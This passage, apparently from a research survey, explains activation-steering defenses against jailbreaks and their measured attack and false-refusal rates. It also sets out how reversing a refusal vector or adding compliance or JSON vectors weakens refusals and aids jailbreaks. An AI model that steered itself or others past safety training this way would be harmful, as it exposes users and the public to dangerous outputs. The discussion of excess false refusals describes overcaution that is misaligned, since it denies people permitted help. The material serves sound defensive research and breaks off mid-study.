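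Position along the rejection direction isn't enough, because some harmless requests also lie far from the refusing end. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured a "harmfulness direction" using harmless and harmful requests that the model had answered. Since the model complied with both groups, the difference between them reflects harm and not the decision to refuse. The safer a request looks on this scale, the more the program pushes toward compliance:

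h becomes h + λr × rejection vector + λc × compliance vector

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average steering strengths for one family of jailbreaks were 0.22 toward rejection and 0.03 toward compliance. For the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, they were 0.08 toward rejection and 0.32 toward compliance. Without the compliance vector, the defense blocked about as many attacks, but the model answered only 74% of such questions, down from 98%.

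In AdaSteer's published formula, the compliance vector is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction. Both steering vectors therefore act along the same line, and the harmfulness direction is useful mainly for measurement. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusal behaves like a single control, which AdaSteer adjusts using two measurements.

AlphaSteer needs neither a threshold nor a fitted line. It computes the vector from the activation itself in a way that gives almost nothing for harmless requests:

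h becomes h + λ × D × P × h

P and D are matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that two harmless requests gave (3, 0) and (5, 0) while a harmful one gave (4, 2). The second number is always 0 for harmless requests. The defender chooses P to erase the first number and keep the second, which turns the harmless activations into (0, 0) and the harmful one into (0, 2). The defender then fits D to turn (0, 2) into the refusal vector. A matrix always turns a list of zeros into zeros, so the harmless requests receive no push at any steering strength.

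The directions that harmless activations never use form a null space. Real activations rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Sheng and colleagues treat the directions that harmless requests use least as if they were unused. They calculate P from a sample of harmless prompts, so harmless requests are protected only if they resemble that sample. They fit D by least squares on malicious prompts. The same calculation would also give no push to some harmful requests, such as one with the activation (4, 0) in the example.

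### Steering without a stored vector

*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that tracks how widely one layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, rather than using a refusal vector. It measures this spread with entropy, scaled to be 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is even across all of them. Some harmless prompts naturally produce broad attention and some attacks produce narrow attention, so the absolute level does little to distinguish them. The defense therefore uses the entropy near the end of each prompt as that prompt's baseline.

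During the reply, the program subtracts the baseline and a small margin from the current entropy. It divides the result by a running measure of how large such deviations have been, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. A moving average of these numbers gives a control signal, C, which rises only if the deviation persists. The program then multiplies the layer's update to the most recent tokens by:

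ω = 1 − β × C, but never less than −1

If β were 2, a signal of 0.25 would halve the update, 0.5 would cancel it and 0.75 would reverse it at half its size. This is still mathematically equivalent to adding ω − 1 times the layer's own update to the stream, but that vector differs for every token and prompt.

Dang and colleagues removed the parts of TERM one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B. False refusals rose from 1.4% to 77.8% without the baseline and to 83.4% without the moving average. When they let TERM shrink updates but not reverse them, the share of attacks it stopped fell from 97.0% to 41.7%, so it needs reversal to stop most attacks. It is less clear why reversing a layer's update leads to refusal. A later check showed that activations for harmful prompts moved toward the refusal direction and those for harmless prompts moved away from it, but this doesn't explain the effect.

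### How the defenses compare

Zhao and colleagues and Dang and colleagues used the same three models and seven types of jailbreak, including role-play, ciphers, other languages and automatically generated wording. They measured false refusals on XSTest and a similar set of questions, OKTest. For general usefulness, they had a judge compare replies to ordinary instructions with those of the undefended model, so that a win rate of 50% means equal quality. In each cell, the figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order:

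| Defense | Attacks stopped | False refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38%, 41%, 30% | 6%, 5%, 14% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| CAST | 63%, 42%, 34% | 5%, 4%, 18% | 38%, 48%, 50% |
| AdaSteer | 92%, 92%, 86% | 2%, 9%, 7% | 50%, 48%, 48% |
| TERM | 97%, 98%, 89% | 1%, 1%, 7% | 51%, 52%, 49% |

AdaSteer and TERM stop far more attacks than CAST, mostly with fewer false refusals than the undefended model. The gap between AdaSteer and TERM is less certain. Dang and colleagues seem to have copied the attack results for earlier defenses from Zhao and colleagues instead of rerunning the tests, because the figures are identical apart from one corrected entry. Small differences in setup could therefore account for part of TERM's lead.

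Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same three models with a slightly different mix of attacks, and measured false refusals on XSTest alone:

| Defense | Attacks stopped | False refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48%, 21%, 25% | 8%, 3%, 18% | 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 100%, 100%, 99% | 96%, 28%, 94% | 10%, 5%, 4% |
| CAST | 81%, 67%, 73% | 10%, 6%, 24% | 31%, 27%, 25% |
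| AlphaSteer | 92%, 97%, 98% | 9%, 4%, 21% | 48%, 48%, 49% |

The fixed refusal vector stops nearly every attack by making the model nearly useless, which is why the refinements exist. AlphaSteer keeps most of the protection while raising false refusals by one to three percentage points. Its scores on a test of school mathematics stayed within three points of the undefended models' scores.

These tables don't show how AlphaSteer ranks against AdaSteer or TERM. CAST stopped 42% of attacks on Qwen in one set of tests and 67% in the other, so the setup alone can shift a result by 25 percentage points.

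Results outside the three main models are more modest. Dang and colleagues also ran TERM on six sizes of Qwen3. TERM raised the share of attacks stopped by 42 percentage points on the 1.7-billion-parameter version but by less than 2 on the 8-billion one. On the 14-billion version, false refusals rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 9B stopped about 95% of the attacks without TERM, which left little room for improvement.

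TERM kept 94% of the undefended model's speed. But these tests used standard attacks that had not been adapted to the defenses. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and works around it, to future work. A condition, a null space and an entropy signal each give an attacker something specific to imitate, so the high scores show how well the defenses work against attackers who don't know about them.

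### When it is the same as steering logits

A model computes each token's logit by multiplying each number in the stream by a weight stored for that token and adding up the results. If a program adds α × v to the stream just before this step, each token's logit changes by α times the result of the same calculation on v, so each token receives a bonus or penalty. Entesari and colleagues' method adds its vectors at this point, so it is equivalent to logit steering.

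Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what the bonuses are when v is a difference of averages. They used a simplified model that has no layers between the stream and the logits and has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering gives:

steered p(token) = original p(token) × exp(α × M(token)) / Z

Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. M is the token's average log-probability after the examples with the property, minus its average log-probability after the examples without it. If "Sorry" is likely after the first group and unlikely after the second, its M is positive.

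This is a tilt applied one token at a time. It is also the DExperts formula, with the first group of examples in place of the expert and the second in place of the anti-expert. If M is 2 for "Sorry" and 0 for every other token, a strength of 1 has the same effect as the classifier in the earlier refusal example.

In the formula, M depends on the examples used to build the vector but not on the prompt, which explains the trouble with fixed refusal vectors. A fixed vector gives "Sorry" the same bonus in every conversation, as a logit bias does, whereas a classifier such as the one in FUDGE reads the text so far and can give the bonus in one conversation and not in another. CAST, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer restore the dependence on the prompt by varying the push. The formula also means that any vector with a nonzero M for "Sorry" changes the odds of a refusal, even if a developer built it for another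 purpose.

The tilt has a less obvious consequence, which is that most favored tokens gain only for a while. Suppose M is 2 for "Sorry", 1 for "Unfortunately" and −1 for "Sure":

| Token | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 5.0% | 34.5% | 69.2% | 94.8% |
| Unfortunately | 15.0% | 38.1% | 28.1% | 5.2% |
| Sure | 80.0% | 27.5% | 2.7% | under 0.1% |

As α increases, a token's probability rises as long as its M is above the average M over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the steered model. That average also rises with α, so the probability of "Unfortunately" rises at first and then falls as "Sorry" becomes more likely. As α increases further, probability concentrates on the tokens with the highest M, which is why heavy steering makes text repetitive.

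Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that when the steering strength α is near zero, the model's prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of α. Steering in either direction therefore increases the error, and doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase. They tested their predictions on 11 real models and 12 properties, such as joy and flattery. As α increased, most of the favored tokens became more likely and then less likely, and the share of replies showing the property mostly followed an S-curve. The error curve was U-shaped around zero.

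Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reached a matching result from behavior alone. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make certain statements, and recorded the probability that its answer fitted a given personality, such as a narcissistic one. They varied the strength of a steering vector and the number of example answers in the prompt, up to 128. Their formula for the outcome is:

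log-odds of the behavior = a × strength + b + evidence from the examples

The constants a and b depend on the model and the behavior, and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. On held-out data, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98.

The log-odds of a behavior change linearly with steering strength, so its probability follows an S-curve, and a given change in strength has the most effect near 50%, as in guided decoding. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the starting odds and the prompt supplies evidence. Their effects on the log-odds add, as the language model's and classifier's terms do in guided decoding. Enough evidence in the prompt can therefore outweigh a fixed amount of steering, and the switch from one behavior to the other can be abrupt.

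### Where the equivalence ends

In practice, programs usually add the vector in a middle layer, and the remaining layers are not linear, so doubling their input doesn't simply double their output. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) measured how each layer responds to small changes in its input, and found that the response was close to linear and similar from one activation to another. The equivalence should therefore roughly hold for a weak push in a middle layer, which would still reach the logits as an approximately fixed set of bonuses, although the later layers will have altered them.

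Skifstad and colleagues point out that ordinary steering ignores this alteration. Their method measures how strongly a property is present at each layer and adds a correction proportional to the gap between that level and a target. It calculates the correction from the responses of the later layers.

A change to the stream also lasts longer than a change to a logit. A logit bonus affects one draw and influences the rest of the reply only through the token drawn. But attention carries information from the streams of earlier tokens to later ones, so a vector added while the model processes the prompt can influence every token of the reply, even if the program adds nothing more. Two runs that have produced the same words so far can then continue with different probabilities, which can't happen with logit steering alone.

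At high strength, the two methods have very different effects. Increasing a logit bonus pushes its token's probability toward 1. A very large steering vector outweighs everything else in the stream, but it doesn't produce very large logits, because a real transformer rescales the stream before computing them. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as α grows, the probabilities approach values that depend on the vector but not the prompt. When they tested a vector for joy at very high strength, words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" were among the most likely next tokens, whatever the subject. Sometimes the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text became incoherent. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that their straight-line relationship held only over a limited range of strengths.

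The last difference is that a steering vector is an estimate that can be wrong, whereas a developer who adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" knows what will change. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behavior and personality, using Llama 2 7B. Earlier work had shown that vectors that succeed on average can have no effect on some questions and the opposite effect on others, and that some behaviors hardly respond.

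Braun found two warning signs that a developer can check before using a vector. The vector v is the average difference in activations between paired contrasting examples. If the individual differences point in many directions, v represents few of them well, and steering is less reliable. Steering also works less well when the two groups of activations overlap along v. Rewriting the prompts that produce the examples didn't solve the problem. Seven prompt styles gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviors. Braun concludes that some behaviors don't correspond to a straight line in activation space, in which case no choice of v or α will control them reliably.

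## What happens when the sign is reversed?

In the earlier refusal example, a guide raised the refusal rate from 20% to 65% by multiplying the odds of refusal by 7.39. If the sign of the guide's weight is reversed, the program divides the odds by 7.39 instead. The odds then fall from 1:4 to about 1:30, which is a refusal rate of 3%. Both cases use the same guide and the same amount of computation.

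### The symmetry argument

The example suggests a general argument that steering serves attackers as well as defenders. It has three premises:

- Access: a person can change the model's token scores or activations while it writes.
- Signal: that person has a guide or steering vector that separates safe replies from harmful ones.
- Capability: the model can still produce the harmful replies, however rarely it does.

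A developer who builds a guide to steer a model toward safe replies has also built a way to steer it away from them, because the sign of the guide's score can be reversed. If the original score multiplies the odds of a safe reply by some factor, the reversed score divides them by the same factor. The tilt is exponential in the score, so changing a score of 2 to −2 changes the factor from e² to e⁻², which is 1 divided by e². A tilt and its reverse therefore cancel exactly.

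The symmetry is in the odds, not in percentage points:

| Refusal rate before | With the guide | With the guide reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 93% |

The guide's log-ratio would have to be 4.6 instead of 2 to bring the last model down to 50%. The symmetry still holds for a model with good safety training, but weak steering toward unsafe behavior has little effect on it.

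Best-of-N is an exception because it scores replies by rank. Its reverse keeps the lowest-rated reply, which changes the score from (N − 1) × log F to (N − 1) × log(1 − F) rather than just flipping its sign. In the earlier example, keeping the best of five replies raised the refusal rate from 20% to 67%, multiplying the odds of refusal by about 8. Keeping the worst of five would lower the rate from 20% to 0.03%, dividing the odds by nearly 800, because a refusal would be kept only if all five replies were refusals. Selection shifts the odds more when it favors the kind of reply that is already more common. If the model refused 99% of the time, keeping the worst of five would lower the rate only to 95%.

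### What steering does to alignment

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out how the strength of a steering vector affects a model's behavior and its usefulness. They measure alignment as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. If B0 is the alignment before steering and r is the steering strength, they prove that:

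alignment ≥ tanh(Δ × λ × r + arctanh(B0))

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1 along an S-curve, and arctanh undoes it.

The proof assumes that steering moves the model's final activations by a distance of λ × r, in proportion to the steering strength. It also assumes that this movement cleanly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones, meaning that for each unit of distance, the logit of every aligned answer rises by at least Δ relative to that of every misaligned answer. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version that allows some misclassified answers, provided the model rarely gives them.

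Suppose Δλ and r are both 1 and B0 is −0.5, which means a quarter of the answers are aligned. Then arctanh(−0.5) is −0.55, adding 1 gives 0.45, and tanh(0.45) is 0.42, so at least 71% of the answers are now aligned.

With only two possible answers, this is the same odds tilt as before. If p is the probability of the aligned answer, alignment is 2p − 1, and arctanh(2p − 1) is half the log-odds of p. Adding 1 inside the tanh therefore adds 2 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 7.39, just as the refusal guide did. The odds rise from 1:3 to 7.39:3, which raises the probability from 25% to 71%.

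The proof works whichever answers count as aligned. If you swap the labels and reverse the vector, the same steps give an upper limit on alignment instead of a lower one. In the example, a strength of −1 would push alignment from −0.5 to −0.91 or below, leaving at most 4% of the answers aligned. The argument requires the reversed vector to move the final activations in exactly the opposite direction, which is roughly true only when the steering is weak.

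The theorem as stated is too generous by a factor of two. Wolf and colleagues' proof ends with a bound containing Δλr/2, which is correct because a logit gain of Δλr multiplies the odds by e^(Δλr), but the theorem omits the 2. With the corrected formula, a strength of 1 multiplies the odds by only 2.72, and the changes in the example require a strength of 2 in either direction.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that strong enough steering guarantees an aligned answer to any adversarial prompt. That guarantee is doubtful in a real model, because the final activations move in proportion to the steering strength r only when r is small. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities stop depending on the prompt at very high strength. Nothing ensures that those probabilities favor an aligned answer. Longer replies need stronger steering because every token has to be aligned, and the required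 strength grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

### What it does to helpfulness

The other theorem concerns helpfulness, which Wolf and colleagues define as the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behavior. They keep the assumption about distance and add that steering shifts the logits of the most probable answers at random. A push toward harmlessness, for example, has no reason to favor the right answer to a question about medical genetics. If P0 is the probability of a correct answer before steering, then:

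helpfulness ≤ P0 / (P0 + (1 − P0) × a × (1 + c × r²))

The number c depends on how much noise the steering adds, and the number a, which is below 1, makes the limit looser. The limit holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers counted, so the probability is 80% when T is 10.

The square comes from the softmax. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering adds 0.5 to the logit of one and subtracts 0.5 from the logit of the other, leaving the right answer alone. The exponentials multiply the wrong answers' weights by 1.65 and 0.61, so their combined weight grows by 13%. Doubling the shifts makes it grow by 54%, about four times as much.

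Reversing the sign only changes which wrong answer becomes more likely, so the limit is the same for r and −r. Attackers and defenders therefore lose the same amount of quality for a push of a given strength. Both benefit from small pushes, where the change in behavior is proportional to r but the loss of quality grows only with r².

### Steering in both directions

Wolf and colleagues tested the theorems on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the version without safety training toward refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered the safety-trained chat version the opposite way. In all four tests, each averaged over 100 prompts, alignment followed an S-curve, and a moderate steering strength changed its sign. With the same vectors, the probability of answering multiple-choice questions correctly was highest near zero strength and fell toward 25%, the rate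 for random guessing, as steering grew stronger in either direction. Scores on a coding test also peaked near zero strength.

The results fit the theory less closely than the curves suggest. Wolf and colleagues fitted Δλ to the results and got values of 0.5 to 3, but direct estimates from the activations were only 0.1 to 0.4. In the tests with harmful instructions, they also used greedy decoding, under which the answer to a single prompt flips abruptly as the strength increases. The smooth curve comes from averaging prompts that flip at different strengths, so it provides little evidence about whether the formula holds for any one prompt. The results do show that steering can move a model either way. But each model had its own vector, built from different kinds of examples, so they don't show that one vector works equally well with either sign.

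Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested that more directly, using single vectors with both signs on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each vector and sign, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the estimated loss on three standard tests within 3 percentage points. On multiple-choice questions set aside for checking, 48 of the 55 resulting settings clearly moved the behavior in the intended direction. Raj then had the models write free-form replies to 24 prompts per behavior, and a language model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 4:

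| Behavior | Steered away | Not steered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy increased with one sign and decreased with the other, as expected from the symmetry argument. Hallucination increased with either sign, which looks more like general damage to the model than control over hallucination. Steering away from refusal reduced it, but steering toward refusal didn't increase it.

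That last result, which would favor attackers, probably doesn't hold generally. The fixed refusal vector that Sheng and colleagues tested stopped almost every attack, but it also made the model refuse far too many harmless requests. Raj ruled out such strong settings by limiting the loss of capability. Raj also built the vectors from multiple-choice answers, which may not capture how a model refuses in ordinary prose, and did not check the judge's scores against human ratings.

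In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a reason the two signs can differ. They suppose that a model works reliably only when its activations are close to those that occurred in training, and that a large enough push in either direction takes them out of this region. As steering strength increases, the log-odds of the steered behavior change linearly at first and then level off. The odds of a coherent, relevant reply are highest near zero strength and fall on both sides. One direction may leave the reliable region sooner, so their formula lets quality decay at a different rate for each sign. The formula closely fits their measurements on two models, but it has enough adjustable parameters to fit many curves.

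Attack research supports the claim that steering tools work for both attackers and defenders. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reverses the effect of safety tuning by contrasting model outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses small models to shift a much larger one toward harmful text. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) frames jailbreaks as the same kind of optimization that defenders use, but with a harmful objective.

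### Where the argument can fail

Reversing the sign requires control over the decoding process. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has that control, but most chatbot users have only some indirect influence.

The capability premise fails when the model doesn't know enough to give a harmful answer, because a tilt only multiplies probabilities and can't supply missing knowledge. Developers can try to make this happen by removing dangerous knowledge from the model or keeping it out of the training data.

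The signal premise is harder to judge, because a signal that is good at identifying one kind of reply can be poor at identifying its opposite. A refusal guide distinguishes refusals from all other replies, including evasions, errors and nonsense. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the time and only one in ten of its other replies is accurate and complete. Then 8% of its replies are useful to an attacker. The reversed guide cuts refusals to 3%, but it raises the probability of every other reply by the same factor, so one in ten of them is still useful and the total reaches only 9.7%.

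Defenders have an easier target than attackers because any clear refusal prevents the harm, and models refuse in a few familiar forms. An attacker who wants the model to do more than not refuse needs a signal for correct and complete harmful answers, which a defender's guide may not contain.

The effect of reversing a steering vector also depends on the examples used to build it, so a vector that works well in one direction may not be useful in the other. Taimeskhanov and colleagues compare two choices for the second group of examples: texts that express the opposite of the property, and texts chosen at random. A negative strength favors tokens that are more likely after the second group. Reversing a vector for joy should therefore make a model sound miserable if the second group was miserable, but only less joyful if it was ordinary text.

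### Who bears the loss of quality?

Even if steering reduces quality equally in either direction, the loss affects different people. A provider that steers every reply lowers quality for all its users. Suppose it receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and steering lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. The provider can prevent at most 1,000 harmful answers, but it gives about 30,000 more wrong answers to harmless questions. Preventing the harm may still justify those extra errors.

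The loss is also hard to measure in advance, because users ask for many different things. The settings that Raj chose to preserve scores on three standard tests still lowered scores on a school mathematics test by an average of 10 percentage points. That figure is imprecise, since the test had only 64 questions and the loss was clear in only 14 of 56 settings. But a provider has to worry about every such task, whereas an attacker cares only about the request at hand.

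*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) reports that a vector can improve results on average and still make them worse for a large share of the data. Developers often build vectors to turn bad examples into good ones without checking how they affect examples that were already good. This is a further problem for defenders, because most of a provider's traffic is likely to be good already.

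Defenders can avoid much of the loss by steering selectively. When Sheng and colleagues increased AlphaSteer's strength, it stopped more attacks and its scores on ordinary tasks held steady, while the methods they compared it with became less useful as they stopped more attacks. But selective steering works only as well as it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Attackers don't need to make that distinction, because they want an answer to every request they send.

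An attacker can also throw away bad replies. Steering that turns nine out of ten answers into nonsense would make a provider's product useless, but an attacker may need only the tenth answer, if they can recognize it. The loss of quality still matters to an attacker when the task is hard. If a plan has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole plan is right 36% of the time. If steering lowers the accuracy of each step to 90%, that falls to 12%, and an attacker without expertise may not be able to tell which version is correct.

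Research on jailbreaks has measured this loss, mostly for attacks that use prompts rather than steering. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some attacks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91% while others caused no loss, and that larger models did no better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found instead that the average loss was smaller for more capable models, falling from 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The newer result covers more capable models, so defenders shouldn't assume that a successful attack will produce a poor answer.

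## Can steering meant to be helpful weaken safety by accident?

Steering can make a model less safe even when nobody reverses a refusal vector. Suppose a provider adds a vector to every conversation to make its product more useful, and users, including hostile ones, control only their prompts. The formula from Taimeskhanov and colleagues implies that such a vector can still change the odds of a refusal. Several groups have since measured the size of this side effect.

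### Two useful vectors

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built two vectors that a developer might want. The first makes a model more compliant. To extract it, they paired 100 harmless instructions with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply, and took the direction that separates the two. The second makes a model write JSON, a structured format that other programs can read and many providers offer as an option. It is the average difference in activations between 400 requests that ask for JSON and the same requests without that instruction.

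Both vectors did their job, on 100 test prompts each:

| Model | Harmless requests refused, before and after compliance steering | Valid JSON, before and after JSON steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9%, 6% | 61%, 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2%, 0% | 63%, 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 18%, 1% | 69%, 81% |

Xiong and colleagues sent the steered models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Without any attack, the compliance vector raised the share of requests that got harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% on Llama 3. The JSON vector, which has nothing to do with safety, raised it from 0% to 11.5% on Llama 2. When they added an automated attack that keeps rewriting the request, the rate on Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 89% with the JSON vector. Two other attacks showed the same pattern on 50 requests, but with so few requests, a rise from 10% to 20% means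 only five more harmful answers, which could be chance.

Steering may simply add to the effect of an attack, though they call it a "force multiplier". In one comparison on Llama 3, the attack success rate was 4% with neither steering nor an attack, 36% with the compliance vector alone, 73% with the attack alone and 93% with both. The vector alone multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 13.5, and the attack alone multiplied them by 65. If the two effects added up in log-odds, as Bigelow and colleagues found for steering and examples in the prompt, the combined rate would be 97%, slightly above the measured 93%.

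This also explains how a vector can look safe until someone attacks the model. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of a harmful answer raises a 4% rate to 16%, but a 40% rate to 75%.

Xiong and colleagues used harmful questions in setting the compliance vector's strength on Llama 3, even though its training data was harmless. They looked for a strength that gave good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on harmful ones. A developer who never tested for compliance with harmful questions might have chosen a lower strength.

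### First tokens and internal representations

Xiong and colleagues explain the damage at two levels. For the first, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the original and steered models' next-token probabilities at each position. The KL divergence between the two was highest in the first few tokens, where refusals usually begin, and then quickly settled. A JSON reply opens with a bracket, so a vector that favors brackets makes "Sorry" less likely as the first word. Once the reply has opened with a bracket, the model tends to continue it.

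The second level is the model's representation of the request. A probe can tell harmful requests from harmless ones by multiplying each number in the activation h by a weight and adding up the results, written w · h. Steering changes this score:

new score = w · h + α × (w · v)

If w · v is negative and α is large enough, steering moves a harmful request to the harmless side of the probe's threshold. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 61% of harmful requests crossed the boundary under compliance steering and 58% under JSON steering.

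This part of the explanation is weaker. The mapping method distorts distances, and Xiong and colleagues describe the line only as illustrative. The two vectors also moved nearly the same share of requests across the line, but one weakened refusals far more than the other. By one judge's count, compliance steering cut Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 86% to 30%, while JSON steering cut it only to 83%.

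The formula also shows that steering with a fixed vector shifts every request's score by the same amount, so harmful and harmless requests stay as far apart at that layer as they were before, and the model can still represent the difference. But the shift moves the requests relative to whatever threshold the later layers learned in training.

### Which vectors do the damage?

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) audited nine vectors on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. The researchers applied each one at several strengths in both directions and sent the models 100 harmful requests, either as written or inside one of two simple attack templates.

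Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector. Without an attack template, the change was usually under 15 points. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect. The traits' names did not predict the effects well. Steering toward sycophancy, perhaps unsurprisingly, made models more vulnerable to attack, but steering toward coordination with other AIs made them safer, and so did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights.

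Geometry predicted the effect better. Li and colleagues computed each vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction and fitted a straight line for each model:

change in attack success rate per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ × cosine similarity

The constant γ₁ was negative in nearly every case, so vectors that point away from refusal make attacks easier. R² is the share of the variation between vectors that the line accounts for. Under one attack template, R² was at least 0.85 for five of the six models and 0.02 for the smallest. Under the other template and with no template, it ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across all six models, including the smallest. These relationships are strong, but each line was fitted to only nine vectors.

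The lines were steeper for larger models. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, γ₁ was −193, so a vector with a similarity of −0.1 would raise the attack success rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength than one at right angles to refusal. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and a longer vector shifts the activations more at the same nominal strength. In the later *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), two of the researchers trained their method at a lower strength on Qwen 14B than on two smaller models because its activations were larger. Some of the apparent sensitivity may come from this difference in activation size.

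### Taking the damage out

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the trouble, a developer can try subtracting it. For a refusal direction r of length 1, the corrected vector is:

corrected v = v − (v · r) × r

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with r = (1, 0) and v = (−3, 4). Then v · r = −3, so v pushes 3 units away from refusal, and its cosine similarity with r is −0.6. Subtracting −3 × (1, 0) from v leaves (0, 4), which has no component along r.

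On real models this helped only a little. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the average change in attack success rate, in either direction, by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The small effect is surprising, given how well the overlap predicted the damage. One explanation is that refusal depends on more directions than r, as research on refusal cones found, and that a vector pointing away from one of them often points away from the others.

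In the same example, suppose the direction that really matters is s = (0.8, −0.6), which is close to r. The original vector pushes 4.8 units against s, and the corrected vector (0, 4) still pushes 2.4 units against it. Subtracting the part along s from the original vector would remove the push, but would leave (0.84, 1.12), which is less than a third as long as the original. A developer who removes too much may lose the behavior the vector was meant to produce. Later layers can also turn a vector that is at right angles to refusal into one that isn't.

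Li and Kasneci therefore let an optimizer search for the direction to remove. (They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering.) The optimizer tries to keep refusal words at least as likely on harmful requests as they were without steering. It works under two limits: the model's behavior must stay close to what the original vector produced, and refusals of harmless requests must not rise. They tested the result on vectors for three traits, using plain requests and six types of attack, three of which the optimizer had never seen. The average attack success rates were:

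| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

On average, the corrected vectors had 88% to 113% of the original effect on behavior, depending on the model. The false refusal rate on XSTest was never more than 3.2 points above the unsteered model's. Without the limits, the optimizer raised false refusals by 50 points in a test on Llama. So most of the damage seems separable from the useful effect, at least for these three traits, which the researchers chose because they respond well to steering.

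An easier remedy is to include refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues built another compliance vector from 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful ones with refusals. On Llama 3, harmful requests sent without the automated attack succeeded 5% of the time with this vector, compared with 36% with the first compliance vector and 4% without steering. With the attack, the rates were 76%, 93% and 73%, respectively. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 2% to 1%, but a difference of one request in a hundred is too small to tell whether the safer vector is still worth using.

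Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give reason to doubt that such examples are enough. They compared five steering methods designed to make models answer harmless requests while still refusing harmful ones. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to 97% of plain harmful requests, and four of the five methods stayed within 4 points of that. Under jailbreaks, however, steering lowered the share of safe replies from 55% to between 25% and 36%. The activations of disguised harmful requests lay close to those of harmless ones, so steering the model to answer harmless requests also affected the disguised ones.

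### Vectors from a narrow task

A steering vector can also carry over more from its source than the developer realizes. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

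For each of six models, they fine-tuned a copy on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same coding requests, and averaged the differences in activations. They added the resulting vector to the original model and tested it on 613 harmful requests, mostly unrelated to code, from two benchmarks. An answer counted only if it was both harmful and coherent.

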